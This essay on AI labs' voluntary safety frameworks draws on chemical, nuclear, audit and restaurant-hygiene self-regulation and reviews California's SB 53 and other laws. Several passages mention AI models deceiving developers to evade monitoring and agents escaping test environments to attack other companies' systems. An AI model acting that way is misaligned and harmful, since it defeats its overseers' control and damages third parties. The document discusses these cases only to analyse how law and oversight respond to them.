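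An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that protected them, as AI companies did with their commitments to the White House. By this reasoning, a lab's promise to stop thieves from taking its model weights, which are its most valuable property, is more believable than a promise to prevent a stranger from building a weapon, which mainly protects other people. In 2024, however, labs scored badly on the promise to protect their weights.

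### Adding auditors

Members of Responsible Care had promised to be open about their policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 of their plants with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other members in 1996, but when the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, use these results to explain why the association eventually turned to outside reviewers.

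From 2005 the programme required every member to be certified by independent auditors and to renew the certificate every three years. The industry had already cited this plan in its defence in 2002, when the Duke Chronicle reported King and Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited their research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

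The plants' records do not support that optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with non-members' before and after the change and found no detectable effect. Li and colleagues found no detectable effect on accidents.

| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Estimated effect |
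|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–96 | toxic emissions | joining: no improvement, possibly slower progress |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 | 1988–2001 | toxic air pollution per worker | joining: 3–5% more, not distinguishable from zero |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | serious accidents | joining: 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | emissions | certification: none detectable |
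| Li and colleagues | 1,460 | 1995–2010 | accidents | certification: none detectable |

A likely reason is that auditors certify companies for having a system to set and track environmental goals, even if those goals are modest. Certification could still have made membership more informative by driving out companies that didn't want auditors on site, but these studies measure how plants changed, not which companies stayed.

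The American Chemistry Council still points to the audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to that cut. In the period that King and Lenox studied, the whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions, and members did not improve faster than non-members.

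Expulsion may matter more than auditing. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and the four programmes differ in many other ways. But it fits the theory well, since a polluter gains little from a membership it expects to lose publicly.

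### Plants that chose to be certified

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Like Responsible Care, it requires a management system and sets no limit on emissions, but it has relied on outside certification from the start. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied about 3,700 American plants and found that certified plants complied better with environmental law. It allowed for the possibility that law-abiding plants were more likely to seek certification, and still attributed part of the difference to joining.

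The evidence on pollution is more mixed. In a draft review of earlier research, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) single out two studies as the most systematic, one of them also by Potoski and Prakash. Both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. But King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, found no such improvement. In their data, a certificate was mainly a sign to outsiders that a plant was working on its management system.

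Responsible Care modelled its audits on ISO 14001, so auditing alone cannot explain why ISO 14001 has the better record. Perhaps the difference is that companies seeking an ISO 14001 certificate chose to be judged on their environmental management. Many members of Responsible Care never made that choice. They already belonged to a trade association that lobbied for them, and they stayed when it added a code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that belonging to the association before the code existed was one of the strongest predictors of taking part. Some AI labs acquired their promises in a similar way, at the Seoul summit.

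When a company joins a voluntary programme can also show how serious it is. Under Climate Challenge, an agreement with the US Department of Energy, electricity companies volunteered to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that participants as a whole cut their emissions no more than non-participants did. The companies that joined early made real reductions, while those that joined late mostly just got credit for taking part.

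The early joiners had also been under more political pressure in their home states. Their joining date therefore helped to predict what they would do, but it was poor evidence of conviction, because a company that cared little about the climate could have had the same reasons to join early. The same pressure might also have produced the reductions without the agreement, so it is hard to say how much the agreement added.

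### Promises made in front of an inspector

The state mostly stayed out of these programmes. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what happens when it gets involved. From 1993 to 2003, they followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. A plant that used the offer was in effect promising to police itself, and they examined which plants kept that promise.

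Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

The finding about past records is a selection effect, so outsiders should read a promise together with the history of whoever makes it. The finding about inspections instead concerns the conditions in which a plant carries out its promise. Regulators usually inspect the plants they suspect most, which should make heavily inspected plants look worse. It is therefore less likely that those plants had better results simply because inspectors visited good plants.

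The example of the two labs shows how inspection can make a voluntary promise more informative. Suppose again that there is an even chance the promise will require a pause, that a lab gains 3 from being believed, and that the committed lab loses 4 by pausing while the indifferent lab loses 20. This time, a lab that breaks its promise loses 10 if it is caught. If outsiders detect three breaches in ten, a lab that breaks its promise loses 3 on average. Both labs sign, and both would break the promise, because even the committed lab would lose more by pausing. If inspectors detect nine in ten, the average loss from a breach rises to 9. The committed lab would now pause when required. Its expected loss is 2, less than the 3 it gains, so it signs. The indifferent lab would still break the promise, but its expected loss is 4.5, more than it would gain, so it stays out.

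Signing was voluntary for both labs in this example. The law only made it harder to lie, and outsiders could then use the signature to tell the two labs apart, which they couldn't do before. If the law had required both to sign, outsiders would have learned nothing about either lab from its signature, however good the inspectors were. The plants that promised under threat suggest that compulsion can also weaken follow-through on promises, perhaps because people who feel forced do the minimum.

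American nuclear power has a voluntary scheme backed by a regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite researchers who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Because almost every operator belonged, the inspections rather than membership separated good operators from bad. Operators took the inspections seriously because a government agency could act on them.

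### What safety frameworks have, and what they lack

Outside audits are rare among AI labs, and the ones they promise are less useful because they check procedures rather than performance. Anthropic's yearly reviewers, for example, check its procedures, much as the chemical industry's auditors check whether a company has a management system. King and Lenox thought that a scheme needed "informed outsiders" who could investigate how individual companies performed. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came closer to this kind of investigation.

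No one can expel a lab from a safety framework, because each lab writes its own. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing are still signatories. An industry association could make a good framework a condition of membership and remove members that ignored it. Lenox considers expulsion the most practical penalty, because antitrust law prevents competitors from fining or boycotting one another.

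Early adoption is the one feature that some labs have, and their frameworks had firmer wording. But Responsible Care shows that being early is not enough. Its founding members polluted more than average, and the companies that joined over the next six years looked similar. Outsiders can learn something from early joining when the first companies take on a burden that later ones can avoid. Anthropic's first pause commitment might have been such a burden if the company had expected to keep it, but publishing a document early demands much less of a company.

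Before 2026, no inspector checked whether labs followed their frameworks. Journalists, researchers and the labs' own staff did, and they caught some breaches, such as xAI's missing model card. But they could not demand to see a lab's test results or visit its offices.

### How far the comparison goes

In one respect, AI labs should be easier to tell apart than chemical companies. Most Americans could not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company gained little by acting alone. Only a handful of labs lead the AI field, and customers, recruits and officials know them by name. Chemical companies also all adopted the same code, whereas each lab writes its own framework and could use it to show how it differs from the others.

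However, the same statistical methods cannot be used on AI frameworks. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies, so they could compare members with non-members of the same size in the same line of business. Twelve frameworks are too few for that. Labs also change too quickly. A chemical plant was still recognisably the same in 1996 as in 1987, but most frameworks are less than two years old and companies have already rewritten several of them.

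The greatest difficulty is that most of the harms frameworks address have not happened. The accident study implies a rate of about four serious accidents a year per 100 chemical plants without Responsible Care. At that rate, twelve AI labs would together have about one accident every two years, and it would take decades to find out whether better frameworks prevented any. Catastrophes should be far rarer. A lab with an empty policy and a lab with an excellent one may therefore both go years without one.

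Studies of pollution avoided this problem because plants release emissions every year and federal law has required them to report those emissions since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without the compulsory register, nobody could have disproved the claim of Responsible Care's members to be the cleaner part of the industry.

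## What do the laws fix, and what do they leave to the labs?

AI labs in the United States had no duty comparable to the chemical industry's duty to report emissions until January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. The law requires each large lab to publish a safety framework, but the lab still writes it.

A law can require a lab to publish a safety framework, to follow it, and to include in it measures the state has chosen, such as a particular test or level of security. If the law imposes only the first two requirements, the lab decides how much to promise, and the state can punish it for breaking those promises.

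| Law | Publication duty | Adherence duty | Content duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | yes, with redactions | yes | ten topics, no standards |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | yes | yes | much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | yes | yes, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | much as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | yes | named risks and required steps, but labs set the limits |

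### Whom California covers, and for which dangers

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any company that has trained or begun training such a model has some duties under the law, but only a "large frontier developer", defined as one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, needs a framework.

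A computing threshold is easy to apply because a lab can work out in advance whether it will exceed it. But a lab that learns to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final version only the legislature can change it.

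California did make one decision for the labs, which is how large a disaster a framework must address. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first policy, which focused on thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

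### Ten topics and no standards

A framework must describe how the lab "approaches" ten topics. Several are familiar from voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and reviews before a model's release. Others are the use of outside assessors, incident response, internal governance, and the risks of models the lab uses only internally. The lab must also explain how it takes account of recognised standards and when it will update the framework.

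The word "approaches" leaves a lot of room. One lab could write that outside testers will have two months with every new model, another that it will consult outsiders when it thinks this useful, and both would have addressed the topic. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires labs to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The statute gives no official the power to reject a framework as too weak.

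In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee labs' safety measures and set standards for auditing them. The legislature then narrowed SB 53 to meet objections. It dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made labs' assessments of internal risks confidential.

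*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also gives a rationale for the light touch. Governments that regulate AI early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts labs to design their own precautions, because the labs have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do so that public bodies can check it.

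SB 53 relies much more on trusting labs than on verifying what they report. The state receives reports but has no inspectors in the labs, and the legislature removed auditors from the bill. Ziosi and her coauthors accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, but they call the law a critical first step. Evidence about what labs promise and report would indeed help legislators write a better law.

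### A lab's own words become enforceable

The law's main addition to the voluntary system is a duty for large labs to follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can sue a large lab that doesn't. The law also bars any lab from making materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and bars large labs from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

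A large lab must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Releasing Grok 4 without a report and publishing the Gemini 2.5 report late would both break the law today if the models were above the computing threshold.

However, a lab can change its framework whenever it likes, without giving notice beforehand. If the change is material, the lab has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but no official has to accept its reasons. A lab can therefore rewrite a promise it expects to struggle to keep, as long as it does so before breaking it. Escape clauses also still work, because a lab that uses one is following its framework.

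The duty to give reasons is still a gain, since Google DeepMind and xAI gave none when they weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025. Under SB 53, a lab has to publish an explanation that others can compare with what it does next. An invented explanation might also violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

A lab can also choose which document the law binds it to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The adherence duty does not cover promises made only in that policy, but the ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company says about them.

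### What the state hears and what the public hears

Labs must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer therefore might not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

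Large labs also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, so the public sees none of this directly. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents without naming any lab. Secrecy may make labs more willing to report, and publishing some of the details could help attackers. But customers and job applicants will not be able to use the yearly summaries to tell which labs are careful.

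Staff are the other source of information. A lab may not stop employees who handle critical safety risks from reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with power to act, or punish them for doing so. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These rules do not protect disclosures to journalists, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. For the staff they cover, part of Anthropic's unusual promise not to gag people who raise safety concerns is now a legal requirement.

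### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large labs. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law sets the same revenue threshold as California's but gives labs only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 included a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

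This fits a pattern that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

Illinois went furthest on verification. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large labs to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require such audits. Audits make it harder for a lab to break a promise unnoticed, but if auditors check a lab only against its own framework, a lab that promises little will pass easily.

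The European Union comes closest to setting the substance of labs' safety duties. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives labs a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

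The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It requires outside evaluation of models, with some exceptions. It also comes close to a compulsory pause commitment, since signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The labs define what is acceptable by setting measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. European law therefore requires a stopping point and leaves the labs to propose where it is, although a regulator, the AI Office, sees the framework and can challenge it.

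The AI Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

### Whether Washington has overridden the states

President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, restricted some federal funding for states that keep them, and called for a national framework to displace them. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing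 AI laws anyway.

Congress could override state AI laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That would replace California's disclosure rules with a much stronger power over releases. Neither draft had become law by mid-November, when Newsom was still attacking Washington for its lack of any meaningful oversight.

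### The safest framework promises little

A law that requires labs to follow their published frameworks, without specifying what the frameworks must contain, gives labs a reason to promise less. If a lab writes "we will test every three months" and tests late, it breaks the law and the Attorney General can act, but the same delay probably wouldn't be a violation for a lab that wrote "we will test regularly," even though both labs met the requirement to publish.

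A sincere lab has this reason as well. If the testing deadline that Anthropic missed by three days had been legally binding, the company would have admitted a violation by disclosing the lapse. California sets fines according to severity, so a three-day delay might cost nothing. Even so, a careful lawyer would advise the company to leave the deadline out of its next framework, and perhaps to say less about missing it.

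The duty to give reasons applies only when a lab changes its framework, so a lab that starts with a vague one never has to explain what it left out. Labs that made firm promises before the law took effect must either weaken those promises in public or accept that they are now enforceable.

### When would a $1 million fine change a decision?

The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. For the smallest lab that needs a framework, with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in a fifth of the lab's revenue, and the lab can follow its framework only by delaying the release. If it simply loses the income for each day of delay, the fine is larger than the lost income only if the delay lasts less than four days.

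| Yearly revenue | Income lost per day of delay | Longest delay worth accepting to avoid a certain $1 million fine | The same, if the chance of a fine is one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $274,000 | 3.7 days | 22 hours |
| $20 billion | $11 million | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have justified a delay of about five weeks for the smaller lab and less than a day for the larger one. Under the final law, the Attorney General might find several violations in one release, such as a skipped test, a missing report and a false statement about both. Three maximum fines would justify a delay of 11 days for the smaller lab. In Europe, a fine of 3% of $20 billion would be $600 million, or almost eight weeks of the larger lab's income from the model.

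A fine of $1 million can still change decisions that cost less than that. Writing a framework, publishing a model report and filing an incident form on time take some staff and legal advice, so the fine is well matched to the publication duty. It is a poor way to enforce a promise to delay a model, because a delay could cost the company more than the fine.

The usual reply is that the fine is the smallest part of what a lab would lose, because a state lawsuit over a broken safety promise would be public and could worry customers, recruits and investors far more than the fine would. The law also makes a breach more likely to come to light, because it protects staff who report it, and executives who deny it risk a second violation.

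The earlier inspection example suggests how much this could matter. When outsiders caught only three breaches in ten, even the committed lab preferred to break its promise. If protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to five in ten, a lab would lose 5 on average by breaking its promise. The committed lab loses only 4 by pausing, so it would pause. The indifferent lab would still make the promise and break it. Making a promise it did not intend to keep would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of discovery rose above six in ten. The fine itself could be close to zero in all these cases.

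I find this reply convincing for clear promises and weak for vague ones.

A commitment like "we will test regularly" is too vague for anyone to report a breach of it. Damage to a lab's reputation also depends on the public finding out, and the protected disclosures go to officials and superiors, who may keep them confidential. Unless the Attorney General sues or somebody leaks the information, a lab's customers may never hear of a breach.

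### California's proposals to set the standards itself

In 2026 Newsom moved back towards the kind of law he had vetoed. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, he ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom asked how to require independent verification of labs' frameworks, outside safety evaluators, and a "kill switch" like the one in SB 1047. He also wanted labs to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

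California had by then begun to build up a supply of AI assessors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws address verification, the weak half of "trust but verify", but assessors still need criteria to judge a lab against.

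Under the recommendations published on 18 November, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. Labs would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

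Unlike SB 53, this kind of codification adds a content duty. A lab could not escape a state standard by wording its framework loosely, or rewrite the standard if it proved hard to meet. When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, nobody outside the company had the power to refuse the change, but under a state baseline somebody would. A shutdown order would also cost far more than a fine, since the larger lab in the table would lose $11 million for each day its model was offline.

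If every lab had to make the same minimum promises, those promises would reveal less about any one lab's intentions. Outsiders could still learn from whether a lab kept them, and from anything it promised beyond the minimum.

Setting the baseline will be harder than requiring one, because the field has no agreed method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A standard based on today's tests could also soon be out of date, which is the danger that "trust but verify" was meant to avoid. But the state could still strengthen most labs' promises considerably by requiring the best wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the existing frameworks.

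The proposals are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Becerra said trust in AI comes from "verification, not pinky promises" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI labs, urged Newsom not to wait but to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

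## What happened in other fields when a voluntary act became compulsory?

Suppose that 40% of labs are committed to safety, the other 60% are indifferent, and only the committed ones adopt a voluntary framework. Outsiders can then tell which labs are committed by checking which have a framework. If a law makes every lab adopt one, and no lab's intentions change, outsiders know only that each lab is 40% likely to be committed.

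How much information a law hides in this way depends on how well voluntary adoption had separated committed labs from indifferent ones. If 90% of committed labs and 50% of indifferent ones had adopted a framework, a lab with a framework would have been 55% likely to be committed, and the law would lower that only to 40%. If both kinds had adopted frameworks at the same rate, which may be close to what happened after the Seoul summit, the law would hide no information.

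A legal requirement may also reveal facts that voluntary adoption did not. Suppose every lab must publish the result of a safety test that 90% of committed labs and 30% of indifferent labs pass. Outsiders could then distinguish committed labs from indifferent ones better than they could under an imperfect voluntary scheme.

| What outsiders observe | Chance that a lab is committed, after a good sign | The same, after a bad sign |
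|---|---|---|
| Only committed labs adopt a framework | 100% | 0% |
| 90% of committed and 50% of indifferent labs adopt one | 55% | 12% |
| Every lab must adopt one | 40% | – |
| Every lab must publish a test, which 90% of committed and 30% of indifferent labs pass | 67% | 9% |

A law may also improve how indifferent labs behave. Suppose four committed labs each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and six indifferent labs each have a 5% chance. The expected total is 0.34 accidents a year, or about one every three years. If the law lowers the indifferent labs' risk to 3% each, the total falls to 0.22, or about one every four and a half years, even if outsiders can no longer tell which labs are committed.

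Craswell, a legal scholar writing in 2013, separates these two benefits. Some disclosure rules have what he calls a static goal, which is to help people choose among existing products. Others have a dynamic goal, which is to raise the average quality of what is on sale. Diners who learn that a restaurant is dirty can eat somewhere else, but people cannot protect themselves from a weapon built with an AI model's help by using a different chatbot. The dynamic goal therefore probably matters more for catastrophic risks. Knowing which labs are careless is still useful, because officials, investors and recruits can put pressure on those labs.

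### When Britain stopped requiring audits

The closest real test of the argument is a case in which a compulsory act became voluntary. Britain required many small private companies to have an audit, an independent check of their accounts, until 2004, when it let more of them decide for themselves. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, followed 5,139 of these companies across the change. In the first year, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

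The companies that kept their audits got better credit ratings than before. Auditors had checked their accounts in both years, so more reliable accounts do not explain the improvement. It remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The researchers concluded that keeping the audit sent a positive signal, because lenders could now see that these companies chose to be audited without being required to.

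The ratings of the companies that dropped their audits fell, but this is harder to interpret because these companies had both shown that they did not want an audit and stopped having their accounts checked. The companies that kept their audits changed nothing, so they are better evidence of what lenders could not learn under the old rule. In 2003 every company in the sample had an audit, so a lender learned nothing about a company's attitude from its having one. Lennox explains the loss in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, a summary for accountants in Singapore. If Company A chooses an audit and Company B does not, a lender may infer that A is more trustworthy. The lender cannot make that inference if a rule requires both to be audited.

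*Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) also used a natural experiment. It found that companies took on more debt, invested more and performed better once lenders and investors could see that they had chosen to be audited. The effect was stronger for companies short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders. If the same is true of AI, careful but little-known labs lose most when frameworks become compulsory, because Anthropic and OpenAI have many other ways to show what they are like.

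It is less clear what the choice revealed about the companies. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2014), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, concluded that companies choose an audit when it is in their interests. A company that plans to borrow may keep its auditor for that reason alone, whether or not its directors are especially honest. Lenders may not care about a company's motive, since they mainly want to be repaid, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how an AI lab will behave when safety is bad for business.

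Even in the last year of compulsory audits, companies that would later keep them paid an average of £5,680, while those that would drop them paid £4,270. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for company size and audit firm. Companies that did not want an audit had apparently bought the cheapest one that satisfied the law. A lender who looked at the fees in 2003 could therefore have recovered some of the information that was hidden while audits were compulsory.

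When audits became optional, a third of the companies stopped having their accounts checked as soon as they could, so lenders also lost the use of those companies' audited accounts. Dedman and colleagues found that more companies dropped audits in later years. According to ISCA's summary, lenders and possible shareholders use audited accounts without paying for them, so companies left to themselves may buy too few audits. A lab's precautions likewise benefit outsiders, including everyone a catastrophe would harm, and almost none of them pay the lab.

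The British evidence shows that making an act compulsory can hide a good signal, but a voluntary safety framework was probably a weaker signal to begin with. A small company that chooses to keep its audit pays thousands of pounds every year to an outsider who might find something wrong, which is a much bigger step than publishing a framework.

### Why silence does not give bad firms away

Economists' unravelling argument suggests that outsiders may not need a law to find bad firms, because good firms will want to prove that they are good if they can. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) credits the best-known versions to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published them in 1981.

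In a simple example, five restaurants have hygiene scores of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, and each can prove its score to diners at no cost. If none does, diners assume that each has the average score, 80, so the two best restaurants gain by posting theirs. The average among the remaining three is then 70, so the restaurant with 80 gains by posting too. That lowers the average of the last two to 65, and the restaurant with 70 posts. Only the worst restaurant stays silent, and diners can infer that it has the lowest score.

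The argument depends on several strong assumptions, and small changes to them stop the process early. If posting costs a restaurant as much as losing 12 points would, the restaurants with 100 and 90 still post, but the one with 80 does not, since it would gain only 10. Diners then cannot tell it from the restaurant with 60. If posting is free but half of the diners assume that any silent restaurant is average, the restaurant with 70 does better by not posting, because diners' estimates of its score will average 72.5.

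Food companies in the United States could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required most of them to do so. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressing labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. Before labels were required, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not, and their fat content varied widely. Once the law required labels on all dressings, the fattest ones lost a significant share of their sales.

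Unravelling had therefore begun and then stopped. Shoppers could guess that a dressing with no label was not low in fat, but they could not tell whether it was moderately fatty or one of the fattiest, and the makers of the fattiest dressings had profited from the confusion. Craswell adds that the market share of low-fat dressings rose after the law, though he warns that other causes are hard to rule out when average quality improves.

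Little information was lost when the labels became compulsory. The maker of a low-fat dressing could no longer stand out by having a label, but the label still showed the amount of fat, which was what shoppers wanted to know. The British audits were different because the signal was a company's choice to be audited.

Dranove and Jin describe further reasons for silence that could apply to AI labs. A company with good results this year may withhold them because publishing would lead people to expect next year's too, which could be worse. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publish evidence about smoking's long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because smokers might have quit altogether. For the same reason, a lab whose model is safer than its rivals' may hesitate to publish detailed tests of how AI could help with a biological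 weapon.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county's board of supervisors voted for hygiene grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C.

Inspectors had scored the county's restaurants for many years before that, and restaurants with good scores could have posted them in their windows, but apparently none did. Jin and Leslie suggest in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that this may have been because restaurants lacked a standard format that diners would recognise. The twelve AI frameworks also lack a common format.

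The cards also allowed a rare comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure within one county. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display their cards, and many took months to require it. Until then, their restaurants had the same inspections and received the same cards, but could choose not to display them.

Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that the cards raised hygiene scores by 5.3% where display was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was optional. They decline to treat this small gap as strong evidence on whether compulsion added much once a standard card existed. Most of the cities that started with optional display made it compulsory before the end of 1998, and restaurants may have seen this coming.

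Their revenue figures show more clearly how optional display kept low grades hidden. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% for those with a C. Where display was optional, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with lower grades did not do measurably worse.

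Jin and Leslie think that diners in the optional cities misread the empty windows. News reports had emphasised that display was compulsory, so a diner who saw no card probably assumed that the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant with a B could hide it and lose nothing. Outsiders can judge a firm for its silence only if they know that it has something to disclose. When a lab releases a model without a report, outsiders may suspect that it is withholding test results, but they can't notice that a test is missing if they have never heard of it.

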